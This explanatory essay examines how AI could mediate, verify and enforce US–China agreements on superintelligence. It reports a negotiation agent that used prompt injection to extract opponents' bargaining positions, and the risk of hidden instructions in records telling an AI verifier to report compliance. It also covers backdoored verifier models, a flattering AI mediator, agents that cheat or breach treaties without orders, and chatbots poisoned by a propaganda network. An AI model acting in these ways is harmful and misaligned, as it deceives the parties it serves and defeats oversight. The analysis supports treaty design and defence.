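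Neither of these would prevent the war in the three-period example, because both states already know everything. They need a guarantor that can hold the rising state to its promise once that state is stronger. If the promise is to share the benefits of superintelligence, the guarantor might have to enforce it against a state with its own superintelligence.

Governments could make the guarantor's job easier by promising not to build superintelligence yet, instead of promising to share it afterwards. A verifier could detect a forbidden training run while the other side still had time to respond, whereas a promise to share would be tested only after one side had won the race.

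## AI as adviser and mediator

Governments could use AI to work out the terms of a deal long before they trusted it to verify or enforce one. An AI adviser could study a rival's budgets, speeches and past agreements, estimate its priorities, and compare thousands of possible deals. An AI mediator could do the same with better information, because both sides could confidentially tell it what they want.

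### Finding a trade

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a limit on the compute used to train any single model. The United States wants intrusive inspections and, because it has more chips, a high limit. China wants light inspections and a low limit. Each scores possible deals out of 100. The United States gives 70 points to inspections and 30 to the limit, and China does the reverse.

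Each side first asks for its own way on both issues. The obvious compromise, meeting halfway on both, is worth 50 to each side, but a low limit with intrusive inspections is worth 70. Neither side proposes this because it would have to give way completely on one issue without knowing that it would get the other in return.

A good diplomat could find this trade without a computer. But if a treaty covers ten issues with four options for each, there are more than a million possible packages. A computer can score them all in seconds if it is given the value each side places on each option. An AI could also write a single draft, ask each side privately what is wrong with it, and revise it. American mediators used this method at Camp David in 1978 and went through 23 drafts of the agreement between Egypt and Israel. An AI could write a new draft in minutes, though governments would still need time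 to consider it.

Honest scores are hard to get because each side gains by lying if the other is honest. Suppose the mediator tries to give both sides the same score, and the United States claims to care equally about the two issues. The mediator then raises the limit a sixth of the way towards the American position to make up for the apparent shortfall. By their true priorities, the United States gets 75 points and China gets 58. If both sides claim to care equally, the mediator sees no trade to make and may as well propose meeting halfway, which gives each side 50 points, less than if both had been honest.

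### Mediators who know only what they hear

States have even stronger reasons to lie about how much a war would hurt them. Fey and Ramsay (2010) ask in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* whether a mediator can overcome this problem. In a version of their example, country A makes a single demand of country B over something worth 100. A has a 40 percent chance of winning a war. The war would do damage worth 10 to A and either 10 or 50 to B, with equal probability, and only B knows which.

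If A demands 50, B always accepts. If A demands 90, B accepts only if its costs are high. Demanding 90 gets A an average of 60, because half the time B accepts and half the time they fight a war worth 30 to A. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 50 percent chance of war.

B can't prevent this by talking to A. If A believed whatever B told it, B would always claim that its costs were low, because it would then keep 50 instead of 10. Talking to a mediator doesn't help either, because B has the same reason to lie if the mediator passes on what it says. If the mediator passes on nothing useful, B can safely be honest, but A learns nothing.

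Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for any mediator and any rules for the talks, as long as the mediator knows only what the two sides choose to tell it and the secret concerns a state's costs, its resolve or how much it values the prize. The proof doesn't depend on the mediator's intelligence, so it also applies to a superintelligence with no other source of information.

Mediators can be more effective when they have their own information. In 1990, when India and Pakistan were close to war, the American official Robert Gates visited both countries and shared American intelligence and war-game results indicating that neither side would benefit from fighting. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only carried information, without an outside source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. *Third Party Knowledge and Success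 in Civil War Mediation* (2020) similarly finds that mediators' diplomatic knowledge mattered significantly for peace agreements between 1989 and 2005.

An AI mediator would have this advantage if the United States and China both let it test their unreleased models. Analysing satellite images and trade statistics would not be enough, since both countries can do that themselves. After testing the models, the mediator could tell both governments how close the race was, or that their models had the same dangerous fault, without showing either side the other's technology. Each government would have to trust the AI to report the results truthfully.

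Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a mediator's own preferences affect whether anyone believes it. Suppose a mediator knows B's costs but cares only about preventing war. A demand of 50 keeps the peace whatever B's costs are, so the mediator would tell A that B's costs were low whenever it had any doubt, and A would learn little from this. A mediator that also wanted A to do well would have a reason to tell A when it could safely demand more, so A could believe it when it advised restraint. Fey and Ramsay explain that the mediator in Kydd's model must have enough bias, but not too much, and its own source of information.

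If Kydd is right, an AI loyal to a government may be better able than a neutral one to persuade it to make concessions. Washington might be more willing to believe a warning that China would not back down if the warning came from an American AI, and Beijing might likewise be more willing to believe a Chinese AI's warning about the United States. Two AI advisers, each loyal to one government, could therefore do some of what people usually expect of a single mediator, as long as each had good information about the other side.

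### The value of keeping secrets

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, are more hopeful about cases where states hide their military strength. They find that a mediator with no information of its own can help by concealing part of what the states tell it. Unlike a state's costs of war, which directly matter only to itself, its strength also affects what its rival would gain from fighting.

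Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. War would destroy a fifth of the value. Evenly matched states would each expect 40 from a war. A strong state would beat a weak one 80 percent of the time, so the strong state would expect 64 and the weak state 16. A strong state that knows its rival is weak will therefore refuse anything less than 64.

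If the mediator tells each side everything, a weak state is tempted to claim that it is strong. It could then get 64 from another weak state instead of 50, and perhaps 50 from a strong state instead of 36. Only the risk of war with a state that really is strong deters it. To keep weak states honest, the mediator has to let the talks fail 82 percent of the time when both states claim to be strong.

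Now suppose the mediator sometimes hides a state's weakness. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator proposes an even split 31 percent of the time and a 64–36 split the rest of the time. A strong state offered an even split can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. Given the odds, it expects only 50 from war, so it accepts. Weak states now have more to gain from honesty, so talks between two strong states need to fail only 57 percent of the time. The overall chance of war falls from 21 percent to 14 percent.

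Hörner and colleagues find that, in their full model, a mediator who can only make recommendations can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce them. Simple direct talks can't do as well, because each side hears everything the other says. In an early draft, they found that mediators improve on direct talks when the conflict is intense or the states have important secrets, and a race to superintelligence would probably involve both.

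This kind of mediation may suit an AI better than a person. The mediator has to follow the odds exactly and sometimes let talks fail when another proposal might have saved them. A person would find that hard, and the two states might not believe that a person would do it. An AI could run a fixed program that both governments had inspected, on a computer that neither controlled, and then erase what they had told it. But the arrangement depends on confidentiality. If a strong state found out which rivals had admitted they were weak, it would go back to demanding 64.

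Sometimes a government doesn't know what it would accept. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets each party privately many times and helps it discover what a settlement would be worth to it. In the model, this process can always reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't. An AI could hold such meetings with the defence, trade and science ministries at the same time. Help of this kind seems especially useful for AI treaties, because few officials have had to decide how much a month of lead time or a share in a future AGI is worth.

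### A game for training mediators

In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell suggest a way to teach AI to mediate. Two people, Alice and Bob, play a video game with an AI assistant called Medi. Only Bob has the controller, and only Alice knows the goal. Alice can write to Bob herself, which loses the team points, or send a message that Medi suggests, without a penalty. Medi's suggestions will be poor at first, but they may become useful with practice across many players and games.

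In the game described so far, Alice and Bob want the same thing, so Medi only has to help them understand each other. Critch and Russell propose a harder version in which each player has their own goals and can affect the other's. Medi suggests messages to both players and can send them a contract that takes effect if they both agree.

They also warn that a mediator can get both sides to agree by exploiting their disagreement about the future. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80 percent chance of reaching AGI first, and China thinks its own chance is 60 percent. The mediator proposes that whoever gets there first should receive 80 percent of the benefits and the other side 20 percent. The United States then expects 68 percent of the benefits and China expects 56 percent, so both prefer the deal to an even split. But the two estimates add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't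 both be right. If the American estimate is correct, China's expected share is only 32 percent.

When two states disagree about what will happen, a mediator can propose a deal that is effectively a bet, which each side likes because it thinks the other is wrong. Such a deal would turn out badly for one side, but a mediator that refused to propose one might get fewer agreements. Critch and Russell think the only way to eliminate this conflict is to eliminate the difference in beliefs. A mediator meant to produce a lasting treaty should therefore probably try to get the two sides to agree on what they expect before it proposes terms. Critch and Russell consider AI-brokered peace a long shot worth exploring because the benefits could be so large.

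### AI agents that negotiate

Early evidence that AI could negotiate came from Cicero, a program built by Meta. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. In 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous online games and finished in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game. A language model wrote its messages, and a separate planning program chose its moves. Cicero is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose models can negotiate without special training for one game.

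Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues at MIT ran a much larger test in February 2025. Participants from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. The three scenarios were the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

Contrary to what many entrants expected, warm agents generally did better than ruthless ones, mostly because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end in deadlock. Curhan cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

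*Advancing AI Negotiations (2025)* describes two of the most successful agents. One planned at length before making any offer, working out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted, and it had safeguards against revealing this plan. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and had the best combined results. The other used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the AI reading it obeys them, to get its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them for better terms. It claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4 percent on its opponents' ratings of the experience.

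A government that used an AI adviser to talk to a rival would have to worry about prompt injection. If the rival could trick the adviser into revealing the worst terms the government would accept, the government would be better off without the adviser. A mediator with the same weakness could not keep what each side told it confidential, and its usefulness depends on that confidentiality.

Differences in skill between AI agents can also affect the terms of a deal. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than they would have if their agents had been as capable as the sellers'. One agent agreed to pay $900 for a phone although its user's budget was $500. Two percent is a small loss on a phone, but a state might not sign a treaty if it suspected that its rival's better AI had designed the terms. A country that is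 behind in AI would then have reason to prefer human negotiators, or a mediator that both sides could use equally.

More aggressive bargaining can also be profitable, at least in games with no long-term consequences. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and programs that calculate the best offer from probabilities. The calculating programs made the most money, although other players often rejected their offers. A single rejected offer could do far more harm in a nuclear crisis than in such a game.

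### AI mediators between people

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators in an argument about a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong one, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. The 164 human participants all played sellers, and an AI played the buyer. Each pair had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were untrained people recruited online.

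| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended without agreement | 47% | 54% | 58% |

Given the sample size, these differences could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI mediator helped people reach agreement or that the human mediators hindered them.

Sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness just after the AI mediator's messages than just before them, while the human mediators' messages made no significant difference. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. The human mediators often just told the parties that both would have to compromise, while the AI made specific proposals, such as returning the jersey for a full refund and updating both reviews. When the two sides' priorities differed most, pairs with the AI mediator tended to get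 better combined results than pairs with a human one, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Both the AI and the human mediators could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue, a large advantage that no mediator between governments could count on. The participants also had a reason to give honest scores, because their bonuses depended on getting what they had said they wanted. Hale and Gratch therefore tested whether an AI can use information about priorities, but not whether it can get that information from people with a motive to lie.

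In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested an AI in the private conversations that mediators hold with each party before a negotiation. In their first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked to an AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Both groups trusted their mediator more afterward and were more confident of a good outcome for everyone. The AI's errors in judging the students' preferences were 36 percent smaller than the human mediators'.

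But the AI flattered the students. About 37 percent of its messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 19 percent of the human mediators' messages. Students who talked to the AI came to see the issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a person came to see them as less important. If an adviser makes its client care more about every issue, the client has less room to trade one for another.

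Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to flatter less and challenge vague answers. In a second study with 22 students, affirming messages fell to 17 percent, and students still became more confident negotiators. Their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, although the small sample makes this hard to interpret. None of the students went on to negotiate, so neither study can show whether the preparation led to better agreements.

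Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine comes closer to drafting a single text. People write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might support. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one with the broadest predicted support. The participants criticise it, and the system revises it. Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 on experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. They found that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants were members of the British public discussing their opinions. They could endorse a statement without giving anything up, whereas a government that signs a treaty is bound by its terms.

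Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so today's AI mediators may be more skilful. Greater skill would help them find trades and calm people down, but it would not remove the reasons to lie that Fey and Ramsay identify.

### AI in real diplomacy

Diplomats already use AI for some of the work around negotiations, though people still did the negotiating in all the cases described here. The US State Department has a chatbot, StateChat, that helps its staff translate, summarise and draft documents. In 2020, United Nations mediators consulted hundreds of people in Yemen and Libya online, using software from Remesh that sorted their answers and estimated how much support each had. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, has experimented with language models that compare possible terms for ending the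 war in Ukraine.

An older computer program came closer to being a trusted adviser to both sides. In the 1970s, countries negotiating the Law of the Sea disagreed about how much companies should pay to mine minerals from the deep seabed. Nobody had done it commercially, so nobody knew how profitable it would be. Researchers at MIT built a model that estimated profits under different payment schemes. Delegates from rich and poor countries came to rely on it, and it helped them agree on a scheme.

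The United States refused to sign the finished treaty in 1982, mainly because President Reagan objected to its rules on seabed mining. The negotiators had used the model to get good information about a question that nobody could answer alone, but that information could not secure the new administration's support for the treaty.

### From a jersey to a nuclear treaty

A treaty between nuclear powers differs from the dispute about the jersey in more than its stakes. A seller who agrees to a refund can't take the money back after the experiment, and is unlikely to deal with the buyer again. A state that signs an AI treaty has to keep choosing to comply, possibly after its own AI has become far stronger than its rival's. It also has to persuade people who took no part in the negotiations. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so the Senate might reject terms that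 an AI mediator had found to suit the president perfectly.

Washington and Beijing may not know each other's aims well, and a mediator could help with that. But it could not solve the commitment problem in the earlier example of the rising and declining states. A mediator could have quickly proposed the right payments, but the declining state would still have had no reason to expect the rising state to make them.

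But well-designed terms can sometimes make such a promise less necessary. An AI might find a way to inspect a data centre while revealing as little as the missile sensor in the 1987 treaty did. It could also search for a schedule of small steps, such as each side closing a few data centres at a time, so that neither state ever gained enough from the other's latest step to make cheating worthwhile.

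A schedule like this works only if each side can see that the other has taken its step before taking its own next one. It would also fail if a single step, such as one secret training run, could give one side a decisive advantage.

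## AI and the verification of a treaty

Before relying on a limit on AI, the United States and China might each want to check how many chips the other has, which models it trains on them, what its finished models do, and what its researchers are working on.

Chips are the easiest part of an AI treaty to check, because inspectors can count them. A few companies design the best ones and a few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, at about $40,000. Developers need thousands of chips to train a leading model.

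Training runs are hard to check because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Finished models are harder still, because a company can pass a safety test with one model and then deploy a slightly different one. Research may leave nothing to inspect except an idea and a few pages of code. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds the requirement that checks must not expose the developer's secrets.

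### A limit measured in calculations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would ban new runs of that size.

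A limit of 10²⁴ training calculations is low enough to be hard to enforce. A thousand H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, would reach it in 29 days. A cheater would need about $40 million worth of chips and a building with as much electricity as a medium-sized factory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms would make a model trained at the limit more capable every year, so governments might have to keep lowering it.

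In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and monitor each other. Plan A allows much more AI development than MIRI's treaty, but the first step in both is to locate the chips.

### Finding the chips

Each country would first declare its data centres. That would cover most of the chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres too large to hide easily.

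According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would then trace the remaining chips from the factories to their owners through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of all existing chips. They would move those chips to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors, and station more auditors in the factories to make sure new chips went to the same sites. Scott Alexander, who wrote *Introducing Plan A*, contributed to the plan.

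MIRI's treaty would rely more on spies and police. Intelligence agencies would combine sales records with electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

Counting chips needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. A device on each chip that proved its location remotely would make many of these visits unnecessary, but both governments would have to trust the device.

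### Seeing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. A treaty might let companies run finished models for customers (inference) while banning large training runs. MIRI's treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It lists tools that inspectors might use, including measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic.

Electricity use is the simplest thing to check. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts when busy, counting its share of the cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts. If the operator says that most of them are idle, a meter can show whether this is true, but it can't reliably show whether busy chips are training a model or running one to answer questions.

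Network traffic reveals more, because chips training a model together have to keep sending each other their adjustments to it. Suppose inspectors limit each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for sending text to customers. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of adjustments might take up a trillion bytes and need 28 hours to send. In normal training, chips exchange adjustments every few seconds. But newer training methods compress the adjustments and send them less often, so the limit would slow forbidden training without preventing it.

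Inspectors could also check a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire that carries information in or out of the data centre. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short code that would almost certainly be different if even one letter of the data changed. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors can later ask for the data behind any hash, and the operator can't substitute something more innocent because its hash would not match.

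Inspectors would then rerun some of the work. If the operator says that a model answered a certain question, the inspectors put the same question to the same model on a separate computer and check whether the answer matches. This needs only the model and at most a few megabytes of text. To reproduce a step in the training of a very large model, they would need many terabytes of data about the state of the training, so an operator would struggle to pass training off as a series of answers.

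Inspectors don't have to rerun much. If 1 percent of the declared answers are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false answer. Repeated checks also make detection more likely. In *Fides*, an open-source simulation of this kind of monitoring, the chance of catching a small amount of hidden training was about 46 percent in any one period and more than 99 percent over ten periods. These results come from simulated data, and a real cheater would try harder to look normal.

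Rerunning a computation can give a slightly different answer, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation somewhat. Otherwise, inspectors have to accept small differences, and an operator might hide something in them.

An operator might also keep a half-trained model in the chips' memory and work on it between checks. To prevent this, inspectors could make the operator fill the memory with numbers they specify, then require some of those numbers back sooner than the operator could recalculate them. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that is developing the technique, estimates that the process would take about 24 hours for one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system, or about 43 minutes if it left out the disks, which are slow to write to. Amodo scaled up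 both figures from tests on smaller equipment.

If none of this convinced the inspectors, MIRI's treaty would require the operator to turn the chips off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is calculating, but the country would lose any useful work the chip was doing.

Cheaper schemes would check only totals, such as how much of a data centre's compute goes to training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* questions whether this would be enough. A state could stay within a permitted total and still use that compute to train a dangerous military model.

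### What 1.5 percent of the chips could do

Even if inspectors track 98.5 percent of a country's chips, the rest could easily break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. If a country has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and hides 150,000 of them, the hidden chips could reach that limit in less than five hours. In a year they could do nearly 2 × 10²⁷ calculations, enough to train DeepSeek-R1 more than 400 times.

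*Plan A* treats this as a smaller problem because it focuses on how long a cheater would take to reach superintelligence, which it estimates at more than a decade. The answer depends heavily on how much research slows down with less compute. Suppose all the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years. If research speed were proportional to compute, 1.5 percent of the chips would take 133 years. If it rose with the square root of compute, they would take 16 years, and with the cube root, eight. Nobody knows which is closest to the truth, and *Additional research for Plan A* calls its own modelling of secret projects a "current best guess".

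Two things would make a secret project weaker than these figures suggest. The cheater could not easily buy more chips, so its share would shrink as the legal stock grew. In one version of Plan A, the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, a quarter of 1 percent of the world's total of about 200 million. The chips would also be hard to hide, since 150,000 H100s would use about 210 megawatts, as much as a small city. Spreading them across 150 buildings would make them harder to find, but they would have to work together over slow connections. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run of this kind has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models.

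Plan A would also help the cheater by requiring AI companies to publish almost all their research, which would give a secret project the world's best methods. The project would be competing against states that had agreed to go slowly, and even at a tenth of full speed it could overtake any that had stopped.

If both countries hid the same percentage of their chips, the risk would also be greater for China. America has 16 times as much compute, so if each country hid 1.5 percent of its chips, America's hidden chips would equal about a quarter of China's entire stock. China might therefore want America to account for a larger share of its chips than China does.

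### Research that needs few chips

Research into better algorithms is the hardest thing to verify, and it could make hidden chips far more useful. MIRI's treaty would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. It would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

Plan A also aims to slow progress in algorithms, but it calls for researchers to publish what they find. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that this does too little, because researchers who share their ideas freely will probably discover a much more efficient method. The reader wanted to penalize the spread of new knowledge and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could secretly use it.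 Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter rules but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

Neither approach can guarantee that nobody has a good idea, so a treaty based on compute can only buy time.

### Using AI to search

AI could help soonest in the search for hidden data centres. The evidence is scattered among satellite images, customs forms, electricity bills, and orders for transformers and cooling equipment. AI systems could read all of it, which no team of analysts could do.

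Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings with enough power for 1,000 chips, and ten of them contain a secret data centre. An AI system flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Inspectors then have 109 buildings to visit instead of 10,000. But only one in 12 of the flagged buildings contains a secret data centre, so a flag would justify a visit but not an accusation.

A government can use AI to monitor its rival without the rival's permission. IFP, a Washington research institute, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute abroad. MIRI's proposed treaty would protect such efforts, so that neither side would have to rely on an international agency. But the rival can also use AI to forge plausible records or to test which disguises fool a system like the one watching it. And unless the treaty allows surprise inspections, a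 government that is suspicious of a building may have no way to look inside.

### A sealed inspector

In Coe and Vaynman's analysis, the ideal inspection reveals whether a state is complying without revealing its other secrets. The missile sensor used under the 1987 treaty came close to this, but it only had to recognise one type of missile.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar method for data centres. The inspected state stores its records and gives the other side only their hashes. When challenged, it puts a random sample of the records into a sealed computer system, which releases an answer in a form that both sides agreed in advance. The inspecting state relies on the system to answer correctly, and the inspected state relies on it to reveal nothing else.

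China and the United States could verify compliance with a treaty without agreeing on a chip that both trust. Each country could supply its own computer. They would give both computers the same records and release an answer only if the two outputs matched. If China had rigged its computer to clear China, or the United States had rigged its computer to smuggle out secrets in its answers, the outputs would differ and no answer would be released.

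An ordinary program could do the simpler checks, such as whether a rerun produced the same answer. An AI model could do harder ones, such as judging whether unfamiliar code was a disguised way of training a model, or reading a laboratory's internal messages for signs of banned research. Human experts could do these too, but they would remember what they read, whereas the AI model could be erased after giving its verdict.

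A longer verdict from the AI could reveal more of a government's secrets. A yes or no each month for ten years would reveal at most 120 bits of information, about as much as 15 typed characters, while a one-page explanation could contain the key to a new training method. But if the AI gave no reasons, a government accused of cheating would probably deny it, and its accuser would have trouble convincing allies. The treaty could deal with this by requiring human inspectors to visit after a guilty verdict, before any punishment.

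Both governments would have to trust the model. Its developer could have trained it to clear any data centre whose records contained a secret phrase, and nobody can yet reliably find such a backdoor in a large model. Running the model on two computers wouldn't help, because both copies would have the same flaw. Each side could instead bring its own model, but each would suspect the other's of bias. Accidental errors would also be a problem. If a model wrongly flagged 1 percent of compliant data centres at each check, monthly checks on 100 such centres would produce about one false accusation a month.

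Both states would also have to trust the hardware that runs the AI. A computer might leak secrets through its power use or radio signals, so the inspected state would want to keep it in a shielded room on its own territory. The other state would then worry about tampering. Inspectors from both countries could guard the room together, much as rival parties watch a ballot box.

The model's inputs might be the weakest point. Even a perfect model can't find a violation in records it never receives. Taps on the wires make it hard to leave out part of a known data centre's traffic, but they can't reveal a data centre the inspectors don't know about. The inspected state could also hide instructions in its records for the model to report compliance, the trick that won one AI agent good terms in the MIT negotiation contest.

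An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A state could prove that an approved model had produced a certain answer without revealing the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats these proofs as a second choice until the technology matures, because producing one takes far more computing than the computation it verifies. They are also better suited to exact statements than to judgements, such as whether a project's real purpose is military.

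### How much of this exists

Governments could start counting chips and turning them off as soon as they agreed to, but they cannot yet prove what a large data centre is doing while it runs.

In 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concluded that checking AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. This would require special equipment in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for Plan A would take one to two years. Kokotajlo estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. This is cheap compared with what companies are spending on AI.

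Verification equipment is still in small trials. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot the firm is building, which uses network taps and rerun calculations on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures and successes. Under a treaty, the equipment would have to work in large data centres with thousands of racks, whose operators would have a national intelligence service to help them cheat.

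Amodo has also reviewed the 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's approach needs. According to the notes that accompany *Fides*, it found four under way, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. Those numbers add up to 18, so either one is wrong or a task was counted twice. Even so, most of the work remains to be done, and one to two years looks optimistic unless governments start paying for the work. IFP wants the American government to organise a consortium of companies and researchers and to build one fully verifiable data centre, which would be a much better test than a single rack.

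### The last step before AGI

Verification may work well for years and then fail when it matters most. Tan argues that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes breakout, his term for the final stage, less stable.

In his model, the first state to deploy AGI takes the whole prize, so a treaty deters cheating only while the other side has time to respond. If inspectors need one month to discover a violation and the other state needs two more to restart its own programme, a cheater gets a three-month head start. That gains it little if AGI is three years away. But if both states have advanced under the treaty until AGI is two months away, whichever breaks the treaty first will win before the other can respond.

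Good inspections could make this worse because both governments would learn exactly when they had reached that point. Each would know that the other knew, and might break the treaty for fear that the other was about to. *Racing to the Precipice* found something similar when teams learned that they were close in capability.

Plan A may be particularly exposed to this because it lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. *Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because states could quickly use them for an intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo answers that if the deal breaks down, states should destroy the data centres built since it was made. But a state that had decided to race would seem to have little reason to destroy them.

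A treaty that stopped AI development earlier would leave more time to respond to cheating. MIRI's proposed treaty would halt progress before AI could automate AI research, so a cheater would have more work left to do, although better algorithms could reduce it. Quicker detection would also help, but only if the other state could restart its own development quickly.

Tan's own remedy is to combine verification with sharing the prize, but no inspection can make the winner hand over the loser's share.

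## AI as guarantor of promises

A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but no court can do this to the United States or China, so each keeps its promises only for as long as it wants to. A guarantor would have to make a state keep a promise after the state no longer wanted to. AI might make this possible because states increasingly act through AI systems, and a state could build those systems to refuse to break a particular promise.

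### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that states use AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to attack each other's power grids. An American agent could still plan troop movements or look for flaws in American software, but it would refuse a general's order to cut off Shanghai's electricity.

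Human officials already provide some of this protection. Some refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and others hold back because they fear prison or foreign sanctions. An AI agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law lacks these restraints. The article cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. An agent might also break a treaty without orders if it judged that doing so would benefit its government. The other side couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, so even a government that meant to keep its promise would have trouble proving its good faith.

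The agent would follow one treaty rather than all of international law. Before acting, it would look for terms that its plan might breach, work out what they mean and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse to act if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. A full analysis of every action would be slow and expensive, so the agent might rely on rules of thumb for routine work, much as people consult a lawyer only when unsure.

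Since AI can read very long documents, a treaty could have separate rules for individual military bases, undersea cables or data centres, though diplomats would still have to agree on each rule.

An agent might look for loopholes. It could reason that the treaty doesn't apply to it because treaties bind states and it is not a state. To prevent this, the treaty could name the agents it covers, and each state could accept responsibility for what its agents do. Teams of agents are a harder problem because each agent could conclude that its own task was legal. One could map a power grid, another could find a flaw in the grid's software, and a third could write a program to exploit the flaw. A government could also give the forbidden job to a private company, unless the treaty required companies to use treaty-following agents too.

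### Who decides what the treaty means

By default, the agents would use the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require interpreting a treaty in good faith, according to its purpose and the ordinary meaning of its words, and considering how the parties have since applied it. AI models are already fairly good at legal argument. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The judges gave the submissions average to superior scores but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

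Evidence of how the parties have applied a treaty is easy to fake. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pro-Russian network called Pravda that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what AI models learn. In tests, leading chatbots then repeated false stories at least a third of the time. A state could flood the internet with false records of treaty practice in the same way.

Governments may also want agents that behave like their own lawyers and choose whichever defensible reading suits their client. If a ban on training new models was unclear about whether it covered small updates to existing ones, American agents might make updates that Chinese agents thought illegal.

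The treaty could instead set up a tribunal whose rulings all the agents had to follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases, so the agents would have rulings to consult before a real dispute arose. This would leave people in charge of interpreting the treaty. But if the tribunal strayed too far from what the two governments had intended, one of them might withdraw.

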